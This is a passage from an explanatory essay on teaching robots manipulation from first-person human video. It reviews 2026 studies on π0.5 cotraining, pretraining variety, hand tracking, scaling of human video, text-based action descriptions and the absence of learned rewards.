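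The human teachers wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist. They recorded five hours of egg sorting and three hours of each of three other tasks, 14 hours in total. Software reconstructed their head and hand movements from the video, and the researchers added written descriptions of the subtasks. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal shares of human data for the new task and robot data for the most similar task the robots already had. The model learned to predict subtasks and movements from both kinds of data.

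Each test included something that only the human video had shown.

| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | This kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | This bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs into two cartons | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of runs that succeeded completely, the third gives a score for objects put in the right place, and the fourth gives sorting accuracy. Trained without human video, the robot could pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it ignored their colour.

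Kareer and colleagues ran each test only 20 to 40 times. With 20 runs, the dresser result would be 10 successes instead of 5, a difference that could be luck. The spice result is too large to be luck, and performance improved on all four tasks.

The model learned both what to do next and how to move from the human video. On the spice and dresser tasks, using human video for both worked better than using it for only one. When it was used only to train subtask prediction, the model correctly predicted that a necklace should go in the jewellery box, but the robot sometimes put it in the organiser. When it was used only to train movement, the model kept predicting that the robot should pick up a spice bottle long after it had done so.

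### What the robot data had to contain

To find out when human video helps, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with less varied pretraining, the training a model receives before fine-tuning. They used 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data, and added data from other types of robot in a final version. For each version, they fine-tuned one model with human video and one without.

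"Scale" here means the variety of the robot data, since the amount of human video stayed the same. Human video did not help at 0 or 25% of that variety, and on the dresser task it brought no gain even at 50% and may have done some harm. The gains were clear at 75 and 100%, and adding other types of robot increased them further.

The effect is clearest in egg sorting. Without human video, more varied pretraining soon stopped helping, because no robot recording showed eggs sorted by colour. With human video, performance rose steeply as the pretraining became more varied. The robot data evidently enabled the model to learn sorting from a person, though they did not teach it to sort.

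Kareer and colleagues say transfer appears beyond a critical threshold of pretraining. They tested six levels, with a few dozen runs at each, which is too few to distinguish a threshold from steady improvement.

They also compared human data with data from the target robot, the one that would do the task. For eggs and the dresser, human data worked nearly as well. For the table, the score was 25% with human data and 65% with target robot data. (The paper doesn't explain why this 25% is so far below the 63% in the main results.) On the same task, about seven and a half hours of recordings from a different robot arm also helped, but less than recordings from the target robot. This fits the idea that a person is like another robot, though the evidence comes from a single task.

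### The part that engineers still supplied

Kareer and colleagues say that their method uses no explicit alignment. By this they mean that they added no training objective to make the network represent human and robot data alike, and did not edit the videos to make hands look like grippers. But they did choose how to describe human movements in terms a robot could use:

- They defined a human "end-effector", the counterpart of the robot's gripper, from points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger.
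- They described the movements of both hand and gripper relative to their current pose.
- They used the movement of the teacher's head as a stand-in for the movement of the robot's wheeled base.
- They did not estimate how far a human hand was open, so the model learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data only.

They also made the recordings resemble robot data. Teachers repeated each task in separate runs, kept their hands in view, and wore wrist cameras like those on the robot. These cameras improved results on the table and dresser tasks but not on the other two.

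In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, the engineers wrote most of Ψ, the list of matching actions, before training began. The network had to learn Φ, the list of matching states, which meant recognising that a hand above a brown egg and a gripper above one are at the same point in the same task. The experiment is good evidence that varied robot data help a network learn matching states, but it provides little evidence about whether scale could supply the matching actions.

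If a teacher carries two eggs to the carton in one hand, the recording shows the palm making one trip, but a two-finger gripper needs two. Neither the definition of the end-effector nor the relative movements can turn one trip into two. The robot would have to have learned from its own data to carry eggs one at a time, as the robots in this study had.

Li, Prakash and colleagues tested several of these engineering choices in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026). They used 28 hours of video of people cooking in their own way, without trying to move like a robot. On six tasks, a robot trained with this video and a small amount of robot data succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 12.0% with the robot data alone.

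The gain from human video depended on how closely object sizes matched in the human and robot images. The cameras had different lenses, so the same object could appear at different sizes. On one task, adding human video with matched sizes roughly doubled the success rate achieved with robot data alone. When the sizes were badly mismatched, the robot succeeded 25% of the time, no better than the 26% it achieved without human video.

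Success also depended on keeping part of the network separate for each body. When human and robot actions shared the same input and output layers, as in an earlier Physical Intelligence model, success fell from 41.5% to 17.5%. Li and colleagues explain that if a network represents a person's view of a cup and a robot's view of it identically, shared layers have to output the same movement for both, even though the person may be about to drink from the cup and the robot about to stack it.

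This result is compatible with the findings of Kareer and colleagues. Only the vision encoder in Li and colleagues' network was pretrained, and π0.5 also gained nothing from human video when it had no pretraining. In addition, the teachers in one study demonstrated set tasks for the camera, while those in the other just cooked. Neither study tested whether a model with varied pretraining could learn from natural cooking without separate layers.

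### Do human and robot data have to look alike inside the network?

Kareer and colleagues propose that varied pretraining data explain their result by leading the model to represent a task in the same way whichever body performs it. They base this on two-dimensional plots of the fine-tuned models' internal representations of human and robot recordings. Without pretraining, the human and robot recordings formed separate groups. The groups increasingly overlapped as the pretraining became more varied.

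The overlap and the gains from human video increased together, but varied pretraining could have caused each independently. Later studies disagree about whether overlap is necessary.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, compared a VLA with a world-action model, which predicts both how the video will continue and what the robot should do. As they added human video, human and robot representations moved closer together in the VLA but not in the world-action model. Yet the world-action model controlled the robot slightly better. *EgoWAM* (2026), by contrast, reports that a world-action model brought human and robot data together on a task in which a robot puts a cup on a saucer, while behaviour cloning kept them apart.

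Zha, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *EgoLAP*, found a pattern between these extremes. Their model's representations of human and robot images remained easy to tell apart, but both were arranged by skill, so images of folding were near other images of folding. For each robot image, they found the human image with the most similar representation. That image showed the same skill 76% of the time with their full training method and 51% of the time in a version without written explanations of the movements.

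Complete overlap would be harmful, as Li and colleagues' argument about separate layers implies. A useful representation has to encode both the stage of the task and whose hand is performing it.

### Adding more human video

Other researchers have increased the amount of human video. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video for *EgoScale*, a project led by Nvidia. They retargeted the human finger movements to a robot hand with 22 joints, then fine-tuned each model on up to 100 robot demonstrations per task. The five tasks included separating one playing card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe.

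Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, with no sign of levelling off. The error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily too. Zheng and colleagues describe it with the formula

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D,$$

where L is the mean squared error and D is the amount of video. They give D in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested, and each doubling of the video reduces it by about 0.002. The fit is almost perfect, but it rests on only five amounts of video.

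The choice of action description also mattered. Models that learned only wrist movements from the video did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Models that learned fingertip positions did better but were inconsistent.

Even 20,000 hours of human video did not remove the need for matched human and robot recordings. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and at least 100 human ones. This worked only if the model had first trained on 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings of similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. With both the matched recordings and the 20,000 hours of video, the robot scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles. Models lacking either one failed. They conclude that human video makes robot data more effective but does not replace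 it.

Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. They measured the model's errors on robot recordings separately for three parts of the movement. With more human video, errors in where the wrist moves fell by 10 to 20%, depending on the model and the robot data. Errors in how the wrist turns and where the fingertips go did not consistently improve.

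They also tested control in simulation. With the full amount of human video, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and the world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. These are 13 and 14 more successes in 240 runs, so either could be chance. The gains are also small for a hundredfold increase in video.

The two studies seem to disagree about fingers, since Zheng and colleagues found large gains on tasks that need skilled finger movements. They used over ten times as much video, which may partly explain the difference. They also measured prediction errors on human recordings, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured them on robot recordings, which is a more direct test of the mapping. Yuan and colleagues suggest that errors in tracking fingers from video hide small movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments when they touch an object. More video of the same kind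 would not correct the second problem.

Hand tracking limited Li and colleagues' results. Their success rate was 41.5% when they tracked hands with several cameras and 24.7% when they estimated hand positions from the head camera alone. Their 28 hours of varied cooking video also worked better than 145 hours of laboratory video with little variety in its scenes, which gave a success rate of 19.4%.

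Several other studies found that human video helps most when some of it closely matches the robot's tasks. In *EgoVerse* (2026), neither eight hours of varied human video nor matched human recordings produced much improvement alone, but the two together did. Adding human data also made one robot worse at bagging groceries, although two other robots improved. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports that matched human demonstrations reduce the amount of robot data a new task needs. It also found that a world-action model can learn from human video without action labels, which would remove some of the engineering.

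The most favourable evidence for human video comes from comparisons with equal amounts of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) found that a world-action model pretrained on up to 5,000 hours of human video predicted robot movements with less error than one pretrained on the same number of hours of robot recordings. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), by many of the same researchers, found the same advantage in simulated task success with 500 to 5,000 hours. In both studies, every model then trained on the same robot demonstrations, which could have supplied what the human video lacked. *HumanScale* describes its results as preliminary.

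### Describing movements in words

Zha and colleagues train a model with text descriptions of movement. Their software converts each second of human or robot motion into a phrase such as "move forward 3 cm, rotate clockwise 14 degrees, and close gripper". For some recordings, another AI model also explains the movement in writing, based on what the hand is touching and what the motion should achieve. The robot's control network is trained with these texts but does not generate or read them while the robot is working.

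They tested the result on 14 simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each, although no model had trained in simulation.

| Training data | Success without explanations | Success with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 7.2% | 18.4% |
| Robot and human | 16.4% | 38.3% |

Human video more than doubled the success rate in both columns, but the form of the action description had an even larger effect. With the same human and robot data and no explanations, a version that used numerical codes like those in π0.5 succeeded 1.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for a version that used phrases. The difference was smaller on a real two-armed robot, where average task progress was 35.2% with codes and 44.5% with phrases. Adding explanations raised progress to 80.1% with phrases but lowered it to 26.1% with codes.

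Zha and colleagues think that phrases work better because the underlying model has already learned what the words mean. If so, some of the correspondence comes from scale, through the text about moving, turning and closing in the model's training data. The rest comes from the engineers, who chose the phrases, the one-second intervals and the viewpoint from which "forward" is measured. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that one second may be too coarse for fast movements that involve contact.

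### What the robot lacks without a reward

All these models learn mainly by copying actions or predicting video. None of them estimates what the teacher wanted, so the robot has no standard of its own for judging a result. If a robot put a brown egg in the carton for white ones, an estimated reward for correct sorting would let it detect the mistake and look for a way to correct it. A policy cloned from teachers who never misplaced an egg has no examples of how to recover, which is the same weakness ALVINN had.

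The explanations that Zha and colleagues added come closest to describing the teacher's purpose, but the AI model that writes them is given the teacher's movement and has to explain why it was appropriate. It doesn't compare possible goals or consider other movements the teacher could have made. If the movement was a mistake, the model will probably still give a good reason for it.

Zha and colleagues also improved their model by reinforcement learning, but they rewarded it for matching the demonstrated movements, so the reward cannot favour a better movement over the teacher's. For future work, they suggest feedback on whether the task succeeded, which would still require someone to supply or learn a reward. Li and colleagues likewise see human video as a way to give a robot a reasonable start before reinforcement learning.

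Supporters of training on more data can reply that a robot rarely needs to know why people act as they do if it has seen what they do in enough situations. Kareer and colleagues do not argue this directly, but they list reward models among the substitutes that researchers used when they could not extract actions from human video. Hand tracking now provides those actions. Kareer and colleagues also point out that language models gained the ability to learn from new kinds of data as they grew, and they expect the same ability in robot models to reduce the need for special algorithms.

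The infants' light box shows how this could work. A model that had seen thousands of people switch on lamps would learn that people use their hands unless their hands are full. A robot with a free gripper could then do what free-handed people do, without having to work out whether the adult cared about using her head. It would also avoid the assumptions about rationality and choice sets that can lead IRL to the wrong reward.

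Skipping the estimate also avoids relying on a machine to infer human intentions. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) concludes that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions or intentions.

This reply is convincing where the recordings cover the situation and the best action is the same for both bodies. Egg sorting meets both conditions because the teachers demonstrated the exact rule the robot would need, and the robot could already handle eggs. The reply is weaker where the robot's best action is one no person would take. A robot with a suction cup should lift a plate by its flat centre, while people hold it by the rim. More human video would only add examples of people holding the rim, so the robot would need recordings from robots with suction cups, or a reward that lets it discover the better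 grip.
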